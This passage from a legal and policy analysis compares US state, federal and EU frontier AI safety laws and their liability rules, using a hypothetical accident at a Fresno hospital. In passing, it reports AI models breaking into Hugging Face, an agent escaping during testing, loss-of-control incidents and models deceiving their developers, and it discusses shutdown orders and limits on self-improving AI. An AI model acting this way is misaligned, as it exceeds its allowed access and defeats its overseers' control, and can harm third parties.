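| RAISE Act as passed | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | None |
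| RAISE Act as amended | None | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| SB 315 | None | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| SB 3444 | None | No enforcement clause | None | None, and it removes some existing claims |

For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million under SB 1047 to $10 million under the first RAISE Act and $1 million under the enacted laws. This comparison slightly overstates SB 1047's strictness, since its penalties at that level applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

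New York's law lets the attorney general seek injunctions and declarations, according to Gluck. The California and Illinois laws do not expressly give that power, and their penalty clauses provide only for money. If a developer announced that it would skip a promised test, New York's attorney general could ask a judge to order the developer to run it. California's attorney general would have to rely on an older statute, as he did against OpenAI.

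### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Amendments in June 2024 added audits to SB 1047, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The audits would have begun in 2028, but the final bill moved the start to 2026.

Anthropic asked for the largest changes to the bill's liability provisions. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Senator Wiener amended it. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should not prescribe them or sue over them before anyone was hurt. It wanted the state instead to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, and to take the quality of their safety plans into account.

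Wiener accepted part of it. His August amendments limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and dropped a planned regulatory division. Anthropic's chief executive then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive talent out of California.

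Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He did not give liability or audits as a reason for the veto.

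Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it overlooked smaller models, applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. Neither covers a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations. His second objection, that SB 1047 imposed strict standards even where the danger was low, better explains why he signed SB 53, because publishing a plan is a small burden for a developer even in those cases. The veto message also called for "severe consequences for bad actors", which is hard to reconcile with SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

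After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. He asked the group for workable guardrails based on evidence about how the models and their risks were developing. In its final report, on 17 June 2025, the group recommended a policy of "trust, but verify" but did not endorse any bill.

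Until then, SB 53 had covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, following the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) noted that, unlike SB 1047, the new bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The July text required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the version that passed in September did not.

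While Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill's lack of new liability as a strength. Its press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, stressed that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The release also described the bill as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law, which would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by dropping them. That is a reasonable case for disclosure, but SB 53 gave up both the state's power to demand reasonable care and the penalties large enough to enforce it, which together made up SB 1047's approach.

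### New York's negotiated amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stronger bill than California's, but Governor Hochul negotiated weaker terms. New York governors often sign a bill only after legislators agree to amend it in the next session. Hochul signed the act on that basis on 19 December 2025 and presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states.

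The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They also changed which companies count as large. The June version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, while the amended law uses the $500 million revenue test. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion on training but sells nothing would have had to meet the full duties under the June version, but under the amended law it has only the lighter duties of a frontier developer, unless it belongs to a group with enough revenue.

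Some changes strengthened the law, including the looser causation test and the state office's power to make rules, which California's law lacks. Gluck notes that New York developers must describe how they "handle" each risk, whereas California developers must describe how they "approach" it. The difference may have no practical effect, but "handle" could imply a slightly greater expectation that the company will do what it describes.

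New York's bill lost its audit clause before Governor Hochul signed it. Advocates had pushed for audits in both California and New York, but neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### How Illinois added audits and ruled out private suits

Illinois legislators often file bills with almost no content and fill them in later. SB 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH", according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a separate frontier AI bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), covering safety frameworks, incident reports and a public computing cluster. The official synopsis of SB3312 does not mention audits.

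Three months later she used SB 315 for an expanded version that required audits. She filed the first of four amendments on 11 May. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Legislators took 16 days to agree on the first compulsory audit of frontier developers in the United States.

At least part of the industry had relied on an understanding that states would follow one framework in the first year of such laws. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network complained that the audit requirement violated this principle of "three states all following the same framework," Schweikert reported.

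Legislators also clarified the audit duty, moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, and added the clause barring private suits. The Daily Herald names no one who asked for the last two changes, which it lists separately from the audit changes that Anthropic and others had sought. New York's law already barred private suits, so the clause also kept the two texts aligned.

The amendment has a legal effect even though the bill already reserved penalties for the attorney general. It settled whether injured people could sue under the bill before a court could consider the question. Illinois courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a statute that doesn't mention one. They ask whether the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute protects, whether the injury is of the kind it aims to prevent, whether private suits would fit its purpose, and whether victims would otherwise lack an adequate remedy.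 Patients injured in an AI attack could have made a good argument on the first two points. They would have struggled with the last, because they can still sue for negligence.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed position

OpenAI has moved from opposing state regulation to asking for more of it, but it has consistently sought a single set of rules. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444, the Illinois immunity bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, has a nearly identical provision. The bill would also count compliance with another state's similar framework, and it would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

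By late May 2026 OpenAI was backing SB 315, which offers no immunity. MultiState reported that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard, a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism". Under this strategy, enough large states would pass matching laws to create a working national rule, which Congress could later adopt.

On that reasoning, OpenAI's switch from supporting SB 3444 to supporting SB 315 makes sense. SB 315 uses the definitions OpenAI already had to follow in California, so it added little work apart from the audit. SB 3444 would have given Illinois a very different law, and it had drawn strong criticism for protecting careless developers. OpenAI gave up the prospect of immunity but accepted no new liability, because SB 315 leaves injury law unchanged. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI also asked California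 to strengthen SB 53.

Anthropic's views have changed less than its endorsements suggest. In 2024 it wanted developers held responsible for actual catastrophes and opposed detailed rules. It later supported SB 53, opposed the immunity in SB 3444 and backed audits in Illinois. These positions are compatible with its 2024 view, because both enacted laws let developers choose their own precautions and neither shields them from lawsuits. The main addition is the audit, which lets outsiders examine a company's safety work before anyone is hurt.

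### The hospital accident under four laws

The Fresno accident, which followed a skipped safety test, destroyed $2 billion of equipment and data. If each of the 60 injured patients lost $5 million, the total loss is $2.3 billion.

#### SB 53

California could collect up to $1 million because the developer broke its own framework, and perhaps another $1 million if the developer had falsely stated that it ran the test. Together, those penalties would be less than 0.1% of the loss. The patients and the hospital group could still bring their ordinary claims, but they would have to prove that the test would have made a difference.

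The accident is large enough to be a critical safety incident, so the developer would have to report it to the state, but the public could not see that report. Anyone could compare the framework with the model's transparency report and notice that the results of one promised test were missing, but nothing would require the developer to explain why.

#### SB 315

If the accident happened in Chicago in 2029, Illinois could also collect $1 million for the broken promise. If a court treated a false statement about the test as a second violation, the total could reach $4 million. The victims would have the same kinds of claims as in California.

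The public would learn much more, because the next audit report should describe the skipped test as a material deviation. The act requires the auditor to give "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". If the developer had skipped the test to meet a launch date, the report should include that reason, unless the developer could justify redacting it. The patients' lawyers could then quote the reason in their complaint before seeing any internal documents. But the report might appear a year or more after the accident, and the patients would still have to prove causation.

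#### SB 3444

The state would collect nothing, and there would be no incident report or audit. The developer would normally lose its immunity because it had not followed its own protocol before release.

The clause on European and federal rules might still protect the developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer with a similar protocol counts as meeting all the conditions for immunity once it agrees to follow the European requirements or signs a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The clause requires the developer to have "produced" a protocol, but does not repeat the condition that the developer followed it. A court might apply that condition anyway. If it didn't, the hospital group could recover nothing for its ruined equipment unless it proved intent or recklessness, even though the developer had broken its promise.

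#### A strict liability law

Under a strict liability law that imposes no safety duties, such as one modelled on the Future of Life Institute's bill, the state would again collect nothing, but the victims could claim the full $2.3 billion without proving that running the skipped test would have made a difference.

Collecting the money would be harder, because a developer with $600 million available could pay only about 26% of what it owed. Because the test would be irrelevant to the claim, the lawyers would also have less reason to ask why the company skipped it. A private settlement would leave the victims far better off than an Illinois audit would, but the public might learn less from it about the developer's safety practices.

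### California's December 2026 bills

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced a package of bills that would go well beyond all of these laws. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, meaning systems that develop more capable successors with little human help. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on two of the bills, identifies the moratorium as SB 11.

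#### AB 1: evaluators and emergency orders

AB 1, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that public accountability cannot depend on companies' willingness to share information. The main changes are:

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
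| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident report | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Report when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Independent oversight | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| State orders | None | Emergency orders, including suspending a model |

The lower threshold would make it much harder for models to fall outside the law as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train them. The 25,000 chips that would need about a month and a half to reach SB 53's threshold would reach AB 1's in under five days. The new test for large developers would cover a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has no sales, much as the first RAISE Act did.

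SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess risk, while AB 1 would require them to assess each frontier model before using it internally and before releasing it. The bill would also make the previous summer's loss-of-control incidents reportable.

The state would assign the evaluators to work inside large developers. This avoids the main weakness of the Illinois audit, in which the company chooses its own auditor. In the hospital example, an evaluator could have noticed before the launch that the test was missing. The Office of Emergency Services could also have ordered the company to suspend the model during the attack. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that such orders could cover a model's training, use or release.

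These powers would depend on the judgement of an office that decided in August that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable. A wider definition removes that obstacle, but the office would need technical staff who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm within hours before it ordered the suspension of a model that millions of people use. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, though he expects legislators to fix some technical problems first.

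#### SB 27: limits on AI research

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more ambitious. Developers would have to publish an independently verified monthly report on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit how much computing power a developer uses for frontier research, set a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research.

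Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60% of them for research, 35% for customers and 5% for safety. If the state capped research at 50% and required 10% for safety, the developer would have to move 10,000 chips out of research and add at least 5,000 to safety. But if it then doubled its stock of chips, it could use 100,000 for research, up from 60,000 before the cap. A limit on shares alone would therefore do little to slow a company that is growing fast. Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing limits on how quickly, or even how far, capabilities advance.

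The categories could also be hard to apply. Training that makes a model both more reliable and more capable could count as safety work or as research, and a developer near its limit would have an incentive to choose the label that helps it. An independent check on the chip count would not determine which label is correct.

Mowshowitz writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that the risk of waiting is greater. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills with Encode AI and Attorney General Bonta, told followers that full self-improvement could begin in 2027.

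Support also came from inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backed both bills, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about SB 27's caps on the share of computing power. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills if they pass. A federal law could override parts of them before then.

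#### What the bills offer victims

Bauer-Kahan's office does not mention liability in its summary of AB 1, and Newsweek reports no new right to sue in its account of either bill. AB 1 builds on SB 53, which leaves victims with the claims they already have.

The new duties could still affect those claims. If the Fresno developer had ignored an order to suspend its agent, it would struggle to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. An evaluator's records could also show when the company learned that the test was missing. But the same records might help the developer. If a state-assigned evaluator had watched the launch and raised no objection, the company would make that its main defence.

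## Federal bills and European law

Congress could replace the safety duties that states impose on AI developers, or it could leave those duties in place and block victims' lawsuits. The Fresno patients would sue under ordinary injury law, so without SB 53 they would lose some evidence but still have a claim. Federal immunity from such lawsuits would end their claim even if every state safety duty survived.

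### The executive order and its task force

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a national AI standard. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a June draft bill from two House members as an answer to the White House's call.

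An executive order can't override a state statute by itself. The task force has to convince a court that the Constitution or a federal law already forbids what the state has done. It could argue that a frontier law burdens interstate trade, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the affected pigs. It could also argue that forcing a company to publish its views on risk violates free speech. xAI made a similar argument in December 2025 against another California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data. Courts usually give states more room to require plain facts about a product than opinions, but a safety framework contains both.

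The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. If it sued and won, developers would no longer have to publish a framework or report incidents to the state. Negligence law would still apply to them, as it does to every other business.

### A three-year bar on state rules for development

Congress has much more power to displace state law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

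The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. It defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A state could not require a developer to test a model before release, but it could still regulate how a hospital uses the model afterwards. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with the testing rules in California's December bills.

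The developer in the Fresno case skipped its pre-deployment test, so the draft would probably remove the state penalty for skipping it. The patients' negligence claim should survive, because negligence law does not "specifically" regulate AI. The developer would argue that a verdict against it for skipping a test has the same effect as a state rule requiring the test.

The Supreme Court has accepted that argument in some cases and rejected it in others. In 2008 it held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for approved medical devices also barred most injury suits over them. In 2002 it held that a boating statute that displaced any state "law or regulation" did not bar a suit over a missing propeller guard. The draft's wording is closer to the boating statute's. Even a savings clause does not fully protect injury suits. In 2000 the court rejected a suit over a missing airbag because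 it conflicted with a federal plan to introduce airbags gradually, although the statute preserved injury claims in general terms. If Congress wants to keep negligence suits, it should say so expressly.

State liability laws written only for frontier models would be more likely to be preempted. A state could argue that a strict liability law addresses the harm a released model does, and so does not regulate development. That argument is weaker for an agent that escapes during testing, as in the Hugging Face case, because everything the developer did wrong happened before deployment. Victims might therefore keep their current claims while states lose the power to strengthen some of them for three years.

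In return, the draft offered federal duties that were stronger than California's in some ways. Developers would face audits by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm but omitted models that deceive their developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption.

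Bullock's conclusion seems right for a law that lasts this long. An algorithm that reduces the compute needed for training can make a compute threshold obsolete within a year, and no state could respond until the bar on state action expired.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 gives no agency the power to set such requirements.

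The July bill divides developers by size, measured over the previous three years:

- a *large frontier developer* has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a *very large frontier developer* has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an assessment of whether their frameworks and precautions were good enough, which Illinois auditors do not have to judge.

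Only federally licensed organisations could do this second job. They would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a much greater risk than an Illinois auditor takes by signing a careless report.

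The standard for the assessment is weaker than it looks, because a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if its developer left out an obvious, cheap safeguard. A ban on unreasonably risky releases has the same weakness.

The July bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Its definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if no one is injured. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if its models were above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. This is a serious mistake, because Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computing power than that, and the agency would need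 a new act of Congress to cover them.

The bill would preempt less state law than the June draft. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, states could not create new obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or reports of catastrophic incidents. They could still enforce laws that do not single out developers, which should include negligence law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, likewise says it takes precedence over "new state laws" in those areas.

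On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The revised bill no longer preempts stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

### MONITOR, SAFE and Anthropic's draft

Two more proposals followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

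Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. The table compares the main choices.

| Proposal | Federal safety standard | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None that binds developers | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
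| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Set by the government | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | None, and Commerce could not set one | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

The SAFE draft would have government staff test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because some of the most dangerous failures of 2026 happened in tests of unreleased models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comment on an earlier federal blueprint, argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It also warns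 that a release check will be weak if the agency lacks the capacity to carry it out.

SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028, eight months after the Illinois audit duty begins. But the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

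Hashim and colleagues single out SAFE among the three bills for its liability rules. Much like the New York and Rhode Island bills, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Fresno patients fit this description well, but victims of a terrorist's deliberate use of a model probably do not. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, and mentions civil penalties for violations.

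#### Who may stop a model

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model at once, even before its release, if the danger was imminent. PolicyRisk reports that a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and that a final order would usually last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to make a detailed case to a federal judge, who would decide without deferring to the department or to the model's evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

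Requiring the government to go to court is defensible, because officials could otherwise use a blocking power to punish a company they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with this risk in mind, after the executive branch had targeted the company. A short emergency order followed by a prompt court hearing would protect companies from most of that abuse without requiring the department to win a lawsuit before acting.

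Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would preempt the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The second provision could defeat the nonprofits' request to freeze frontier models, the subject of AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). Injured people could still seek damages if a law barred only court-ordered suspensions. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also considers the draft better than the July FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

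Congress changes over on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. If developers keep their promise to the White House, they will have outside auditors before any statute requires them. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the administration had set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

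The force set deadlines in early December. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards, and may have to renegotiate the contracts.

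These dates are voluntary commitments, so a company that misses them does not violate a statute. In a September letter to senators, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asked Congress for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards, without eliminating stronger state laws.

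The accord could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely announced that its auditor had approved its controls for catastrophic risk might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If all six companies hire auditors, a seventh company that does not hire one will also have a harder time convincing a jury that it followed industry practice.

### Federal bills on lawsuits

#### The AI LEAD Act

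Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems, open to injured individuals, groups suing together, and federal and state attorneys general. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the bill's definition of an AI system covers software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist decisions, so it would reach far beyond frontier models.

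A claimant could rely on any of four grounds: the developer designed the product carelessly, failed to warn properly of its risks, broke an express promise about it, or sold it in a dangerous state. Only the last ground is strict liability. According to PolicyRisk, a claimant relying on any of them would have to show that the claim was more likely true than not, and that the defect was a sufficiently direct cause of the injury.

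The bill would also treat the violation of a safety law as a defect, and would let a jury infer a defect from some incidents themselves. The Fresno patients could argue that the agent was defective because the developer violated SB 53 by skipping the promised test. The developer would answer that SB 53 regulates companies' procedures and is not a product safety law. If the patients won that argument, developers would have the same reason to avoid specific promises as under a rule that treats a violation as negligence.

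A *deployer*, the business that puts an AI system to use, could be liable if it modified the system without permission or misused it. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The Fresno billing company could probably leave the suit this way. This rule puts the cost on the developer, which is best able to change the model, and the solvency condition protects victims if the developer cannot pay.

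The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has a separate title on unconscionable limits on liability, which targets contracts that make a developer's customers give up their rights. The bill leaves states free to give stronger protection. Its section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer", which describes the billing company better than the patients. The patients would have a good argument for being included, because ordinary product liability has long protected bystanders, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

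#### The CLAIM Act

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. A third party is someone who never bought or used the product, such as a patient on a ventilator. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the same aim of helping people harmed by AI systems seek damages.

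How much this would add depends on which part of a lawsuit the act makes easier. A rule that developers owe a duty to strangers would help victims in states where that duty is doubtful but add little in California, where the Fresno patients can already prove one. They need help proving causation, so they would benefit much more from a rule that made the developer responsible for its agent's conduct regardless of what tests the developer had run.

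Trahan has put liability and safety duties in separate bills, CLAIM and FRONTIER. Either can pass alone, which is a political advantage, but Congress could also pass the duties without the liability. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned about this in June. It wrote that liability would give a developer's other obligations "consequences", yet the blueprint under discussion had left liability as a single principle.

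#### Bills that trade one for the other

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would create a federal duty of care and preempt some state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the bill would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. States could still provide stronger protections, and the bill's savings clause may leave much general state law in place.

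Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would preempt some lawsuits against AI developers without changing state safety duties. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield with transparency about a model's training and specifications. The shield would apply when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. If a doctor followed a model's wrong advice about a dose, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not a developer that had published the required documents. The shield would not block claims by the Fresno patients, because nobody gave them professional advice. The bill is narrower than Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected developers in the largest disasters.

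### Europe's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union regulates frontier models through its AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus between state and international rules on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. The European duties go further than implementing and publishing these frameworks.

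The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. Many of the Claude models below the states' threshold are therefore likely to be covered in Europe. The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
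- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe how they mitigate catastrophic risk. A European official can therefore tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate even if it has done everything it said it would.

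#### The code of practice

The act does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, and companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

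Under the safety chapter, a developer defines in advance which levels of risk it will accept and does not release a model that exceeds them. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sends the AI Office its full framework and a report on each model, and publishes summaries where needed to reduce risk.

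Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. This requirement is much firmer than OpenAI's statement in its SB 53 framework that it "may" consult outside experts. It also differs from an Illinois audit, which checks the company's compliance rather than testing the model.

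The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health or property. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have to be reported within five days even if no one was injured, at least if the model was on the European market. The American state laws expressly cover experimental models that a company uses only internally, but the act's duties for those models are less clear.

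#### Fines and other powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum. In the earlier example, skipping a two-week test saved a company of that size $77 million. With a 25% chance of the maximum European fine, the expected fine would be $150 million, so running the test would be cheaper.

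The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In California, the attorney general had to use older statutes to seek an order against OpenAI.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not change the date from which developers of general-purpose models can be fined. But developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

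### European liability law

The AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to fill much of that gap, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The directive would have kept negligence as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, a court could have presumed the causal link. The developer could have rebutted the presumption, and it would still have won the hospital case on the 48% estimate.

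#### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has replaced its 1985 rules on defective products with a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts still decide case by case whether software is one.

If the hospital were in Lyon and the developer released its agent in 2027, the 60 patients would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect injured them. They would not have to prove that the developer was careless, or that the skipped test would have changed anything. A court would ask whether the agent provided the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an agent that attacks hospitals without instructions plainly does not.

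The directive also makes it easier for the patients to prove their case. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patients may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

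In Europe, a developer that skipped an evaluation required by the AI Act might face both a fine and, in a liability suit, a presumption that its product was defective. The developer would argue that the evaluation duty concerns company procedures and is not a product safety requirement, and courts have yet to settle the point. But because the presumption depends on duties that are the same for every developer, rather than on a company's own promises, it gives companies less reason to keep those promises vague.

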